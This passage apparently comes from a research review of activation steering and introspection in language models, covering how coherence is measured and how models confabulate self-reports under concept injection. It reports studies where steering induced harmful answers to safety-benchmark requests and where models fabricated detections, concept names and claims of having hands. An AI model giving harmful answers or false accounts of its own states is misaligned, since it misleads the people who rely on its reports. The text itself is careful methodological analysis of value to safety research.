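The test for detection in Claude has the strictest criterion, because the model must say "yes" and then name the correct concept. But the evidence is weaker because Lindsey doesn't report how the probability of "yes" changed for the control questions. Those measurements could show whether it changes more for the injection question than for a control question that starts at the same probability. In Gemma 3 27B, resetting the gate features removes most of the detections while the injection stays in place. This shows that the "yes" depends on particular intermediate steps, but not that those steps represent the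 model's state as its own.

Intermediate coefficients can produce reports that are accurate, depend on the injection and don't rely on the model reading its own output. The evidence covers only whether an injection took place, what it was about, where it was and how strong it was, and no single model has passed convincing tests on all four. Successful answers usually include other claims too. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Claude correctly reported the concept and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The experiment can confirm the concept but can't check the vividness.

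## Coherence, how it is measured and how it collapses

Lindsey's success rates and Lederman and Mahowald's detection rates both depend on which answers count as coherent. Coherence includes several properties that can fail separately as the steering coefficient grows, and each common measure tests for only some of them.

### Fluency, relevance, identity and truth

An answer is fluent if its sentences are well formed and follow from one another. It is relevant if it responds to the question. It is consistent in identity if the model describes itself as the same kind of thing throughout. An answer can have all three properties and still be false.

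Suppose a researcher steers a model toward "ocean" and asks what kind of system it is. These invented answers show how the properties come apart:

| Answer | Fluent | Relevant | Consistent identity | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a language model." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The ocean covers most of the Earth." | Yes | No | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| "I am a language model, and I grew up by the ocean." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
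| "I am a lighthouse keeper, and I have never left the coast." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Model language am language I." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lighthouse keeper answer is the difficult case because nothing in its wording shows that it is false. We know it is false only because we know what a language model is. If the question were about the model's experience, we would have no such fact to check the answer against.

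Consistency of identity is also hard to define. If a researcher compares the steered model's self-description with the unsteered one, any change counts as a failure, even if the experiment was meant to change it. If the researcher only looks for contradictions within an answer, the lighthouse keeper passes. None of the measures below scores identity separately. A judge may detect a contradiction within one answer, but because it reads answers one at a time, it would miss a model that describes itself as a program in one answer and a person in the next.

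### Perplexity

Aparin and Gaintseva used perplexity to measure how well a steered model predicts ordinary text. To assess an answer written by a steered model, researchers use an unsteered model to calculate the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity partly reflects the answer's relevance if the unsteered model also sees the question, and otherwise mostly reflects fluency.

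Low perplexity means that the text is predictable, and repetition is very predictable. Suppose an answer consists of the word "contentment" 50 times, and that each one is a single token. The unsteered model might give the first a probability of 0.0001, the second 0.05 and the other 48 a probability of 0.95 each. The perplexity is then

exp[ (9.21 + 3.00 + 48 × 0.051) / 50 ] ≈ 1.3

By this measure, the answer is far better than a normal paragraph with a perplexity of 10.

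This happens in practice. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters toward emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation. Each push was a set fraction of the residual stream's norm, from 0.005 to 0.05, and Jeong applied it at every layer, so the pushes accumulated. A separate language model then measured the perplexity of the text. Jeong sorted the models into three regimes, called surgical (the text changes but stays coherent), repetitive and explosive:

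| Model | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.8 | 52.1 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | Surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 47.5 | 41.4 | Surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 39.8 | 25.1 | Repetitive |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat | 60.5 | 19.6 | Repetitive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | Explosive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 28.7 | 1,252.9 | Explosive |
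| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 78.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 40.8 | 958.8 | Explosive |

The perplexity of both Gemma 3 models fell because strong steering made them repeat words, as in "contentment contentment". Judged by perplexity alone, their text would seem to have improved. But the largest fall was in the Gemma 2 base model, whose text Jeong classes as coherent. Perplexity therefore can't separate the first two regimes, and someone has to read the text. Jeong suggests that steering may have improved the coherence of the Gemma 2 chat model, where perplexity fell slightly, but more predictable wording would produce the same fall.

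High perplexity is ambiguous too. At strengths of 0.03 and above, the Qwen models began to write Chinese words that fitted the emotion, such as the word for "invade" under steering toward hostility. A model used to score the text may assign a very low probability to a Chinese word in an English passage, even if its meaning fits.

Self-reports raise a similar problem. An unsteered chat model should assign high probability to the denial of inner states it was trained to give, so that denial would score well on perplexity whether or not it is true.

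### Forms of collapse and repetition counts

Jeong's results show two forms of collapse, repetition and garbled text. Repetition tends to sustain itself, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Jeong also had the models always pick the most probable token, which makes it harder for them to leave a loop.

Another form of collapse is fixation, in which the model writes fluently about the steered concept but loses track of the question, as Claude did with "poetry" at high strength. A fourth form is an answer with almost no content, such as a few formatting marks. When steering is so strong that the output no longer depends on the prompt, the output cannot be relevant.

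A simple and common way to detect repetition is to calculate what share of a text's three-word sequences are distinct. A text of 100 words has 98 such sequences. If the text is one word repeated 100 times, only one sequence is distinct, or about 1%. If it consists of 100 different words in random order, all 98 are distinct, so nonsense gets a perfect score. The measure can also miss fixation, because a model can write about the ocean for several paragraphs without repeating a phrase.

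Generation settings also affect the repetition count. Some researchers apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already written. The penalty can stop a strongly steered model from looping without restoring its ability to answer the question, so a low repetition count is weaker evidence of coherence when a penalty is used.

### Scores from a judge model

A judge model reads the question and the answer and scores the answer using written instructions. It can detect fixation and many kinds of garbled text, which makes it more useful than a word count. But judges in different studies measure different things under similar names.

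Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 score answers separately for coherence and relevance, each from 0 to 100. The coherence score covers logical consistency and fluency. The relevance score covers whether the answer stays on topic, but it also penalizes hallucinations (invented claims), so it partly measures whether the answer is true.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, combined fluency and relevance in one coherence score. On their scale, 0 means incoherent or invalid text, 50 means a partly coherent answer that is confused or rambling, and 100 means the model appears to understand the question and shows no obvious confusion. They counted any answer that scored above 50 as coherent, even if it was only slightly better than a rambling one. They also state that the score doesn't measure factual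 correctness.

A judge model asked about truth could identify the lighthouse keeper answer as false, using general knowledge of what language models are. It would have no such knowledge for checking a claim that the steered model feels uneasy. It could only rate how plausible the claim sounds, and its own post-training may affect that rating.

The way researchers process the scores can also bias the average. Bas and Novak took the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave to the possible scores and combined them into one number. They counted the score as missing if the judge refused or put less than a quarter of its probability on valid scores. If this happens more often with garbled text than with normal text, the average for strong steering will be too high.

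This table shows how the measures would typically respond to each problem:

| Problem | Perplexity under an unsteered model | Share of distinct word sequences | Judge of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Low, so it looks good | Low | Low score |
| Garbled text | High | Often high, so it looks good | Low score |
| Fixation | Often normal | Often normal | Low score |
| Fluent but false self-report | Often normal | Normal | Often a high score |

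### Benchmark accuracy

Another approach is to give the steered model questions with known answers. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) did this for Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user describes a behavior in words. The tool then generates examples with and without that behavior, finds the sparse-autoencoder latents that distinguish the two sets, and chooses an activation value for each latent.

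Sprejer and colleagues used 14 behaviors, such as being humorous, empathetic or misleading, and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The models had to reason in writing before answering, and a judge scored the coherence of this reasoning from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers also asked for the same behaviors in the prompt.

| Model | Method | Behavior score | Coherence | Correct answers |
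|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Auto Steer changed behavior more than prompting did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. The loss depended heavily on the behavior. When the tool steered the smaller model to be educational, the model answered only 24.7% of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Accuracy was 60.8% when the tool steered it to be concise.

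Sprejer and colleagues tested each behavior only at the values Auto Steer chose and didn't vary the steering strength, so their experiment doesn't establish the fundamental trade-off they describe between control and performance. Weaker steering might have kept more of the accuracy.

Accuracy and coherence were only weakly correlated across individual answers. The correlation was about 0.30 in both models, so coherence accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Among answers with the highest coherence score, 10 to 30% were wrong. These were answers to ordinary exam questions, which a model can learn to answer correctly from text.

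Benchmark accuracy also misses some failures of coherence. A model can choose the right letter after confused reasoning, and 30 to 35% of the least coherent answers were correct. A well-reasoned answer can also be marked wrong, because Sprejer and colleagues required an answer tag. A model that still passes an exam at a given strength may lose track of a question about itself, since the vector can interfere with one topic more than another.

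### A dose curve for 50 behaviors

Bas and Novak measured how coherence changes with the coefficient. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 toward 50 behaviors. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviors such as deception, formatting habits, types of people such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behavior, they built a vector from 100 examples that encouraged it and 100 that encouraged the opposite or something neutral. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had the judge score trait expression, which is how strongly the answer showed the behavior.

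As the steering coefficient increased, trait expression on average rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance dropped sharply without an initial rise and approached zero at high coefficients. Trait expression was therefore strongest at a coefficient that had already made the text less coherent and relevant.

The fall in trait expression is compatible with the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which predicts that the target concept only becomes more likely as the coefficient grows, because they defined a concept as a set of tokens. A judge who has to recognize deception or extraversion needs sentences that express it, and a strongly steered model no longer produces them. Bas and Novak found that a minority of behaviors, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering, possibly because a judge can still see unusual spacing in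 meaningless text.

Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steering averages combine weak and strong steering, so they don't describe the results at any particular coefficient. For example, coherence would also average 49 if half the answers scored 88 and the other half 10, even though no answer would score near 49.

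The paper's results for the types of behavior are harder to use because the dose curves and the overall comparison rank the types differently. In the description of the dose curves, types of people reach some of the highest peaks and personality traits peak lower. In the overall comparison, personality traits score 90.8 and types of people only 67.1. Bas and Novak don't explain the discrepancy.

They also found that vectors built from more examples could take higher coefficients before the text collapsed, which they illustrate with a vegan persona. They attribute this to reduced noise in the vector. But the difference between the two sets of activations also shrank as they used more examples. If they steered with this difference without rescaling it, as their description suggests, the same coefficient changed the model's activations less, which may be a simpler explanation.

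Jeong's results for GPT-2 show that content can change abruptly along such a curve. When Jeong steered the model from aggressive toward calm, an independent emotion classifier gave the text a 94.5% probability of anger at strength 0.01 and 4.1% at 0.02, while the probability of joy rose from 0.1% to 52.7%. A study that tested only one of these strengths would have reported almost no effect at 0.01 or a nearly complete one at 0.02.

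### When an effect disappears because the text breaks

When a steered behavior is harmful, the falling half of its dose curve is easy to misread. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B on insecure code, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompts. They steered the original model with the difference and gave it 313 harmful requests from a safety benchmark. They mainly measured the share of all 313 requests that got a harmful and coherent answer.

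At a coefficient of 1, this share was 0.3%. It rose to 8.6% at 2 and 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. All 313 answers were coherent at a coefficient of 1, but only 63 were at 3 and only 4 at 5. The average coherence score at these three coefficients fell from 94 to 26 to 4. The lower shares at 3 and 5 are therefore not evidence that very strong steering made the model safe again.

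Cao and colleagues show the beginnings of two failed answers. The answer at a coefficient of 3 starts with the same formatting marker four times, and the answer at 5 starts with markers that normally end a text. Neither is a refusal, and the absence of disclaimers at α = 6 in Maczan's experiment was likewise not a sign of candor.

The coefficient at which the collapse begins depends on which layers are steered. Cao and colleagues produced this curve by steering layers 0 to 15. When they steered only layers 22 to 25, a coefficient of 3 gave coherent harmful answers to 33.6% of the requests instead of 12.8%. They report 23.3% in their main experiment for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of several percentage points between conditions may not mean much.

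Coherence also depends on which vector is added. When another vector, made by fine-tuning the model on secure code, was added at layers 22 to 25 with a coefficient of 3, all 313 answers were coherent and none was harmful. The paper doesn't compare the lengths of the two vectors, so the secure-code vector may simply have been shorter.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Coherence can also change within a single answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them toward unrelated latents. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they steered it toward a latent for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The judge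 gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

A single score for the whole answer would have hidden this recovery, so the judge divided each answer into attempts and scored how well each one addressed the question while avoiding the steered topic. This score mainly measures relevance, so even a fluent paragraph about body positions scores close to zero.

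McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each latent so that first attempts scored 30 on average. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92. This method compensates for differences in how strongly models respond to different latents, but very different results can produce the same average of 30. One latent might produce answers that all score 30, while another produces good answers that score 90 a third of the time and useless ones that score 0 the rest of the time.

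At the calibrated strengths, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of all answers contained a restart that improved the score. In the four smaller models, less than 1% of answers contained a restart that improved the score. The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

To see how restarts depend on steering strength, the researchers applied the same coefficient to every latent and tried ten values around the average calibrated strength. Restarts were most common slightly below that average, in 2.7% of answers, and successful restarts also peaked there, at 1.0%. Weaker steering left less to correct, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. Each strength had only about 226 answers, so the two peaks represent roughly six answers and two. The general pattern is plausible, but the sample is too small to show precisely where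 the peak is.

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone can make a model interrupt and correct itself. They gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer to continue. It corrected itself 7 to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those cases. The steered model corrected itself 2 to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases. So the text alone can trigger a correction, and steering makes a correction less likely to happen or succeed. By Lindsey's internality criterion, these corrections are therefore poor evidence that the model has noticed, through introspection, that something is wrong with its processing.

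The steered model's improvement after a correction doesn't come only from reading its own text. Its answers improved about twice as much after a natural correction as they did when the researchers gave it an on-topic beginning of the same length. The researchers treat this continued resistance as the more important finding. Setting 26 latents to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, but the researchers caution that the labels on these latents are unreliable and don't show what the latents do.

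The rate of restarts also depends on instructions. It rose to 31.7% when Llama 3.3 70B was instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the instruction may make phrases such as "wait" more likely without improving the model's monitoring. Restarts are therefore an unreliable sign of both coherence and introspection.

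### The largest strength that still gives coherent text

Some researchers search for the strongest steering they can apply before the text collapses. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) wanted to discover what a model had been fine-tuned on. They computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's on unrelated text, then steered the fine-tuned model with that difference. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, this produced text about cakes.

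Their search worked as follows:

1. They rescaled the difference to the average length of the model's activations, so a strength of 1 meant a push as long as a typical activation.
2. They tried the middle of the range from 0 to 100 and had the model write ten answers to one prompt.
3. GPT-5 nano judged whether each answer was coherent. If at least eight were, they continued in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.
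4. They repeated this for ten rounds, which narrowed the range to about 0.1.
5. They ran shorter searches with two other prompts and averaged the three limits.

The search is efficient, but its result is less exact than it looks. A batch of ten answers has a 38% chance of passing if 70% of answers at that strength are coherent in the long run, and a 32% chance of failing if 80% are. Because the search never returns to a half it has rejected, one unlucky batch can shift the limit. Averaging the limits across prompts can also give a strength that is too high for some of them. Limits of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0 average 0.7, which is too strong for the first two prompts.

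To check how much the result depended on the judge, Minder and colleagues repeated part of the search with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.93, with GPT-5 nano allowing slightly higher strengths. The choice of judge mattered much less than the choice of steered model. This is good evidence that the limit isn't peculiar to one judge. However, a constant difference between judges doesn't affect the correlation, which also tends to be high when the limits vary widely, as they did between models. The comparison didn't include human readers.

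Judges agreed less on a vaguer task. For a related method that turns an activation difference into a list of tokens, three judges chose the scale that gave the largest set of coherent tokens. Their choices correlated at 0.46 to 0.65, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the loose instruction lowered agreement. Judges therefore seem to agree more when they only have to recognize a breakdown.

It made sense for Minder and colleagues to search for the largest coherent steering strength, because they wanted traces of the fine-tuning to appear as clearly as possible and could compare them with the known training data. In an interview, that limit only marks the strength above which the text fails too often. Their three prompts asked for a story, weekend activities and a topic of conversation, so the limit could be different for a question about the model's own state.

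### Which answers to count

Once a researcher has decided which answers are coherent, it may seem natural to discard the others before calculating a result. This can reverse the ranking of two strengths. Suppose a researcher runs 100 injection trials at each of two strengths and gets these invented results:

| | Lower strength | Higher strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 100 | 100 |
| Coherent answers | 90 | 20 |
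| Detections among coherent answers | 27 | 10 |
| Detections as a share of coherent answers | 30% | 50% |
| Detections as a share of all trials | 27% | 10% |

The higher strength looks better if the researcher discards incoherent answers, but the lower strength is nearly three times as successful if every trial counts. Both calculations are correct. The first gives the chance that a coherent answer contains a detection, and the second gives the chance that an injection leads to a coherent detection.

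The first percentage is a misleading measure of how strength affects detection, because the 20 coherent answers aren't a random sample of the 100 trials. They may come from concepts the model responds to only mildly, or from concepts it recognizes easily at any strength. To test this, the researcher could look at the same 20 concepts at the lower strength. If the model detected 12 of them there, the higher strength would have made detection worse even in the trials where the answers stayed coherent.

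Discarding answers also makes the result less certain. With 10 detections in 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The difference between 30% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 27% and 10% of all trials would be hard to explain by chance.

Unsteered control trials can add to the problem, because nearly all of their answers are coherent and the filter removes almost none of them. The researcher then compares a small, selected group of steered answers with an almost complete group of unsteered ones. The comparison would be fairer if the control trials used random vectors that made answers incoherent about as often as the vectors being tested.

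In Cao and colleagues' results, the share of harmful answers depends heavily on whether incoherent answers are counted in the total. At a coefficient of 3, 63 of the 313 answers were coherent. Of those 63, 63% were harmful, but coherent harmful answers made up only 12.8% of all answers. At 2.5, they made up 37.4% of all answers. If at least 185 answers were coherent at 2.5, counting only coherent answers would have made 3 look more harmful. Cao and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the total number of requests.

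The same difference affects comparisons between the main injection experiments. Lindsey's 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 is a share of all injection trials, while the 53.9% that Lederman and Mahowald report for Qwen is a share of coherent answers. If only half of Qwen's answers had been coherent, its detections would have been 27% of all trials. Researchers can prevent this confusion by reporting, at every strength, the number of coherent answers with a detection, coherent answers without one, and incoherent answers.

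## Confabulation in fluent answers

A count of coherent detections can still include confabulations, the fluent but false or ungrounded self-reports that a model gives without intent to deceive.

### Applying the definition

Garbled text isn't confabulation because it isn't fluent. Fixation isn't confabulation either, because a model that writes only about the injected concept makes no claim about itself. A lie requires intent to deceive, so a researcher who calls an answer a lie needs evidence, from something other than its wording, that the model holds a different answer internally and gives the false one to mislead.

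By this definition, some false denials are confabulations too. If someone injects a concept and the model outputs "no" out of a learned habit, its self-report is fluent and false. But researchers mostly use the word for invented claims, and most of the evidence concerns those.

An answer can contain several claims, and each needs its own verdict. Suppose a researcher injects "volcanoes" and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. Here are four invented answers:

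| Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Yes. The thought is about an apple." | The name is a confabulation. The "yes" is true, but its cause is unknown. |
| "Yes. The thought is about volcanoes." | Either an accurate report or a confabulation, depending on what caused it. |
| "Yes. The thought is about volcanoes, and it arrived as a red glow." | The same, plus a detail that nothing supports. |
| "Volcanoes form where molten rock reaches the surface." | Fixation, because the answer contains no self-report. |

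The second answer is the hardest to classify. The same words are an accurate report if the model registered the injection and its content, but a confabulation if the vector only made "yes" and then "volcanoes" more likely. The red glow is the kind of embellishment that Lindsey warns about even in successful answers.

### 821 concepts in two large models

Answers like the first one, with a correct "yes" and a wrong name, are common in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments. They added 771 common English nouns to Lindsey's 50 words, choosing them to vary in concreteness and frequency. They injected each concept into Qwen3 235B at 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials. The main analysis of Llama 3.1 405B covers 8 layers and 4 strengths, for a total of 26,272 trials.

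Claude 3 Haiku graded the answers, first sorting them into coherent answers, denials of having mental states, garbled text, off-topic text and answers that mentioned things unrelated to the question. Only the first two groups count toward the reported rates. Haiku then judged whether the model claimed to detect a thought and whether it named the right concept, a wrong one or none. Its instructions were to be very lenient about names, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow".

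| Model | Detection rate, by layer | Correct name, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6% (layer 80) to 53.9% (layer 30) | 1.3% (layer 80) to 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (layer 70) to 31.7% (layer 30) | 0.7% (layer 80) to 12.9% (layer 30) |

Qwen detected the most injections at one layer and correctly named the most concepts at another. At every layer, it detected more injections than it correctly named, and it gave a wrong name or a vague description for the rest.

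The 53.9% figure is somewhat uncertain because Lederman and Mahowald report detection rates of 19.0 to 36.6% for Qwen at layers 20 to 80 in a later experiment, in what appears to be the same condition, and don't explain the difference. Detection exceeds naming whichever figures are right, because correct names reached only 12.0% in that comparison.

### Why "apple"

Qwen gave a specific wrong name in 4,733 coherent answers, and 3,542 of those names (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%.

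"Apple" seems to be a default word for Qwen. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the unsteered model to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but "Pick a random word" lowered this to 2.4%. With the injection prompt but no injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer they examined, so the prompt alone doesn't account for the guesses.

The default-word explanation is even weaker for Llama, which gave "apple" a probability of 0.01% when asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering itself may make "apple" more likely, but they don't settle the question.

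Qwen's wrong guesses other than "apple" were also typical words, and on average they were more concrete and pleasant than the concepts actually injected. They averaged 4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale of concreteness, and 6.59 against 5.79 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness. Llama's wrong guesses showed the same tendency.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They argue that a model with access to the content would make related errors, such as "river" for "ocean". But Haiku was told to count related names as correct, so the guesses it marked wrong were almost certain to be unrelated. The low rate of correct names is better evidence because it already includes the near misses. Qwen also gave the same word for hundreds of different concepts, which supports their conclusion too.

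### Invented hands and other controls

A model can make up the "yes" as well as the name. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials, then injected unrelated concepts. At one setting, Qwen claimed to have hands in 29% of its coherent answers. Qwen has no hands, so these claims are false whatever caused them.

Lederman and Mahowald take Qwen's higher rate of claims about injected thoughts as a sign that it has some access to its own state, because it more often affirms something a researcher can actually do. But a model that affirms whatever sounds plausible would show the same difference without any such access.

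Plain questions produced far fewer false answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 of them, running 750 steered trials per question on each model, and most got a "yes" less than 3% of the time. One exception was a question about whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits. Qwen answered no without steering but yes in 22.7% of steered trials, which fits its preference for "apple".

In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that Qwen had direct access to its own state at early layers, because it reported injections in itself much more often than in another model. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they controlled for length by putting the question about Qwen itself into a similarly long prompt, its detection rate fell to about the same level. A short prompt about another model produced many more false reports than the long one,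 although often still fewer than the short prompt about Qwen itself. They no longer treat the original comparison as good evidence of direct access.

A model can also confabulate an injection without any steering. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B made no false reports in the standard chat format, but it made some when Macar and colleagues presented the exchange as a dialogue between two named characters or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state. In those formats, a report of something unusual is a natural way to continue the text.

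### Separating detection from naming

If detection and naming came from a single mechanism, anything that changed one should change the other. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by priming the models with the right answer. In the standard prompt, the model's first reply is a preset "Ok." They replaced it with the concept they were injecting, such as "Bread." This table shows the largest gains in percentage points, with the change in odds calculated from their figures:

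| Model and layer | Measure | Without priming | With priming | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 75 | Detection | 22.7% | 34.1% | 1.8 |
| Qwen, 35 | Correct name | 6.1% | 23.8% | 4.8 |
| Llama, 40 | Detection | 28.7% | 36.5% | 1.4 |
| Llama, 40 | Correct name | 8.1% | 17.4% | 2.4 |

Correct naming improved more than detection at every layer. The odds show that this isn't just because naming started lower and had more room to improve. But a primed model can copy the word from the conversation, so naming it correctly is poor evidence that the model has read its own activations.

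With priming but no injection, neither model reported an injected thought, so the out-of-place word alone was not enough to produce a "yes". But detection rose somewhat when the researchers combined priming with an injection, so the two abilities are separable but not fully independent.

When the steering stopped before Qwen answered, Qwen named the concept far less often, but detection barely changed. The researchers measured naming by counting appearances of the exact word, because Haiku had sometimes been too lenient. These mentions fell mainly at layers 50 to 90.

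At layers 20 to 40, though, stopping the steering made no significant difference to the mentions. This range includes the layers where Lederman and Mahowald's other controls give the strongest evidence of genuine detection. Steering during the answer can't explain the correct names there, so they must have come from what the earlier, steered tokens left in Qwen's stored results. The experiment separates detection from naming mainly at layers where the evidence for detection is weaker.

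The order of claims within an answer is another clue to confabulation. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test at layers 20 to 35 with strengths of 5 and 6, and recorded where in the answer Qwen named a concept. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35. When a judge model read 2,915 of the layer-35 answers a little at a time, the claim of detection was often clear from the first token, but correct names were rare and came late.

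They suggest that Qwen gives its default guess unless steering has time to displace it. Alternatively, a correct name that appears late may come partly from the answer itself. By the fortieth word, a model steered toward "volcanoes" may have written about heat and rock and inferred the concept from that, which would fail Lindsey's internality criterion.

Macar and colleagues found a more direct separation between detection and naming inside Gemma. Resetting the gate features removed most of the detections, but when the researchers supplied the "yes" themselves, correct naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection also peaked with injection in the middle layers, while naming improved with injection toward the final layers.

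### A comparison with human introspection

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and instead give explanations that seem plausible. Lederman and Mahowald see something similar in their own results. On their account, the model has a genuine signal that something is unusual and then makes up an explanation of what it is.

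The resemblance is limited, because Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with why people judge and act as they do, whereas a model answering the injection prompt has to say what a thought is about. "Apple" also doesn't explain anything in the conversation the way a plausible reason explains a choice. The comparison is useful mainly as a reminder that a model can correctly sense something unusual and still give a false account of it.

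### Evidence that content matters

Some concepts are easier to detect than others. Macar and colleagues could predict about 44% of the variation in Gemma's detection rates from the concept vectors alone. They also swapped parts of the vectors between concepts that Gemma detected often and those it detected rarely. Replacing the component along the direction that best separated the two groups' averages lowered detection of the easier concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%. The choice of concept therefore affects whether the model reports an injection, and the effect isn't confined to one direction.

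This is consistent with the claim that models often can't say what they have detected. A smoke alarm may respond more readily to burning toast than to burning paper without identifying either. "Content-agnostic" is too strong if it means that content has no effect on detection, but it can still accurately describe the information that reaches the model's report.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence that detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept are more closely connected. Across their 24 combinations of wording and background text, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B detected more injections under the prompts that made the concept easier to recover from a list of nine. The correlation was 0.68, which suggests that both tasks draw on a common capacity.

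This measure of detection counts "yes" answers on injection trials without subtracting false positives, so prompts that make "yes" more likely in general also score higher. Information about the concept was highest under a prompt where detection was no better than chance. In two larger models the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

### Coherence filters and steering strength

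All 4,733 of Qwen's wrong guesses came from answers that Haiku had graded as coherent. Haiku's grading instructions include an example of a coherent answer that names the wrong concept: "I detect an injected thought about apple", when the injected concept was "algorithms". A stricter coherence filter wouldn't help because an answer like this is short, grammatical and responsive to the question.

The paper's appendices don't show whether such guesses become more common as steering gets stronger. They report detection, correct naming and coherence at each strength, but not the number of wrong names. Subtracting correct names from detections doesn't give that number, because some detections came with only a vague description.

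The appendices show which wrong guesses are common at each strength. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 and 6, more than 85% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". At the same settings, Qwen's reports about itself most exceeded its reports about another model. So weakening the steering until the text is coherent doesn't remove fabricated names, which occur in fluent text at intermediate strengths, alongside some of the better evidence for detection.

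A researcher can instead ask questions that make fabrication easy to measure. In a comment on *skepticism about introspection in llms*, Godet says he used a localization task partly for this reason, because asking a model whether it detects a change leaves room for confabulation. A model can also make up the sentence number that the localization task asks for, but its accuracy should then stay at chance.

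### One answer, several mechanisms

When a model gives the correct name, the definition of confabulation depends on what caused the answer. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous submission to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains why accuracy can't settle this. It compares two ways in which a model could produce a report R:

grounded: R = g(H, C, D, noise)

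prompt-bound: R = φ(C, D, name of the intervention, noise)

Here H is the model's hidden state, C is the prompt and D is a set of example answers included with it. A grounded report changes when H changes, while a prompt-bound report depends only on the text and on the name the researcher gives the intervention.

Suppose that, for a given prompt and intervention, a grounded model answers "joyful" 70% of the time and "calm" 30% of the time. A prompt-bound model could produce the same distribution by choosing between the two words at random with those probabilities. With the right probabilities for each prompt, it would match the grounded model on every prompt under that intervention without using its hidden state. Collecting more answers under the same intervention would never distinguish the two models, so a researcher has to change the hidden state while keeping the prompt fixed, and change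 the prompt while keeping the intervention fixed.

Concept injection tests whether a model's report depends on its hidden state, H. However, a bias toward answering yes also depends on H, since it appears only when someone steers the model. A report can therefore change with H without being about H, so passing this test doesn't rule out confabulation.

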